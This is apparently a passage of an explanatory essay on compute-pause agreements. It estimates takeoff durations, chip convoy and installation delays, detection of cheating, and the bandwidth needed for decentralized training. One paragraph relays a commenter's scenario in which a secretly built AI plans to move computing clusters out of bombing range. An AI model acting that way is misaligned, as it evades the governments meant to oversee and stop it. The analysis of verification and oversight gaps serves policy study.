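By 2040 capacity has grown another hundredfold, and the same takeoff would last 14 hours, which is less time than a truck would need to travel 1,500 kilometers.

These results depend heavily on the factor of five. The takeoff in 2033 would last 41 days if each tenfold increase only tripled the speed, and three months if it only doubled the speed.

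A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong pointed out another limit. Some research steps, such as waiting a week to see how an experiment turns out, take a fixed time however many chips a developer has. If such steps made up a tenth of the original year and nobody could shorten them, they would take 36 days, and the rest would take another 13 at 25 times the speed. The takeoff in 2033 would then last about seven weeks instead of two, and extra chips could not bring it below 36 days.

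Gan and Forethought disagree less than it appears from their headline figures, which measure different things. Gan's 6.89 months is the shortest window in which affordable monitoring can deter cheating. Forethought's two weeks is the length of an entire takeoff after three years of growth in computing capacity. Gan also has a formula for how long a breakaway program would need to match the first year of progress in a full-speed takeoff when two rivals are equally advanced. After a three-year pause, it would need two months, about four times Forethought's figure, mainly because Gan assumes that extra computing capacity speeds up research less.

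| What the delay is compared with | Length | One week as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's critical window | 6.89 months | 3% |
| Gan's catch-up time for a follower with equal computing capacity | 4.4 months | 5% |
| Gan's critical window with monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 months | 7% |
| A year's progress after a three-year pause, by Gan's formula | 2 months | 11% |
| Forethought's takeoff in 2033 | 15 days | 48% |
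| Forethought's takeoff in 2040 | 14 hours | 12 times as long |

A well-prepared government would need about three days to truck 100,000 GPUs across a country, a delay that matters only in the last two rows. Installation would take three weeks to two months, which matters in more rows. That is 10 to 30 percent of Gan's critical window, and longer than Forethought's whole takeoff in 2033. If Plan A's estimates are right, keeping the chips disconnected could more than double the time a breakout would take, even if they were stored next door to the receiving site. But disconnected chips can't do the safety research that is the reason for building so many under Plan A.

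Forethought leans toward stopping the growth of computing capacity and letting software improve slowly instead. Without extra chips to speed it up, a year-long takeoff would stay closer to a year, and a week's delay would be about 2 percent of it. But software advances are harder to keep from secret projects than chips are.

### When a convoy is a warning

A convoy can warn other governments even if it causes little delay. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovery within the window is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause. A government that sent out 116 loaded trucks would almost certainly be discovered if anyone was watching the sites. If installation took 58 days and training began with the first racks, other governments would have about two months between the first truck and the finished model.

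Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear arms treaty that separates gathering information about cheating from judging how serious it is and having a response ready in time. A convoy helps with gathering information only if it is big enough to notice. Inspectors or satellites could hardly miss 116 trucks, but they might miss the five that could carry enough GPUs to pass the European Union's threshold in a month.

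Judging why the trucks are there is harder, because data center operators also move racks to repair, upgrade or sell them. Satellite images showed vehicles around the tunnels at Isfahan but couldn't show what they carried. An agreement could require notice of every move, which would make an unannounced convoy a violation in itself.

The response also has to be quick enough. Two months should be enough for sanctions or an air strike that governments had already planned. It might not be enough in Gan's model, where the leader responds by restarting its own research and needs to stay ahead.

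Other governments would learn little from a convoy if the violator had already expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the agreement. They would learn more if the violator had called the expulsion a temporary dispute, because trucks full of racks arriving at an empty hall with 183 megawatts of power would be hard to reconcile with that claim.

Neither proposal would normally provide this warning, because both keep most chips in data centers where they can already run. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines an exception in which a secretly built AI devises a plan to move a few percent of Plan A's clusters out of easy bombing range. By Plan A's estimates, 3 percent of the world's computing capacity in 2033 would be three times the 2030 total. A takeoff that used only that 3 percent would last about five and a half months. Moving the chips would take an enormous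 convoy, and other governments would have months to respond.

### Training without moving the chips

Chips that can train a model together from separate sites don't need to be moved. By 2026 the largest successful decentralized training run had reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That run used specialized AI chips. Ordinary devices would be far less practical. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers.

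Even 0.1 percent of a frontier run's operations may be significant under a strict agreement. If such a run takes 10²⁷ operations, 0.1 percent is 10²⁴, the threshold Scher and colleagues propose for their prohibition.

Companies that own fast links between their sites have gone much further. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several of its data centers. Widely dispersed sites are therefore limited partly by the capacity of the lines between them.

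To estimate that capacity, suppose the worked example's 100,000 GPUs are split among 20 sites of 5,000, which together train a model with a trillion parameters. Each site keeps its own copy of the model, which takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. With an efficient method of combining the results, each site sends and receives about 3.8 terabytes every time the sites synchronize.

In ordinary training, the sites would synchronize after every step, perhaps every 20 seconds. To keep the exchange to a tenth of that time, each site would need a connection of about 15 terabits per second, most of what a pair of long-distance optical fibers can carry. If the sites synchronized only every 38 minutes, as in the INTELLECT-1 run, 133 gigabits per second would be enough, about a third of what a single wavelength of light on a modern fiber can carry. Sending the numbers at lower precision would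 reduce both bandwidth requirements.

When sites synchronize less often, their copies of the model drift further apart, because each copy learns from different data between exchanges. Averaging copies that have drifted too far gives a worse model, so the run needs more computing to reach the same quality. The problem tends to grow with the number of sites. INTELLECT-1's model was a hundredth the size of the one in this example, and no public run has shown that the method works at frontier scale.

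An agreement could limit data centers' network connections as well as their chips. Alexander writes that Plan A's data centers would have so little bandwidth that copying a model's weights out would take decades. The 20 sites in the example couldn't complete even one exchange over such connections, so a government that wanted to use them together would have to install faster links or move the racks.
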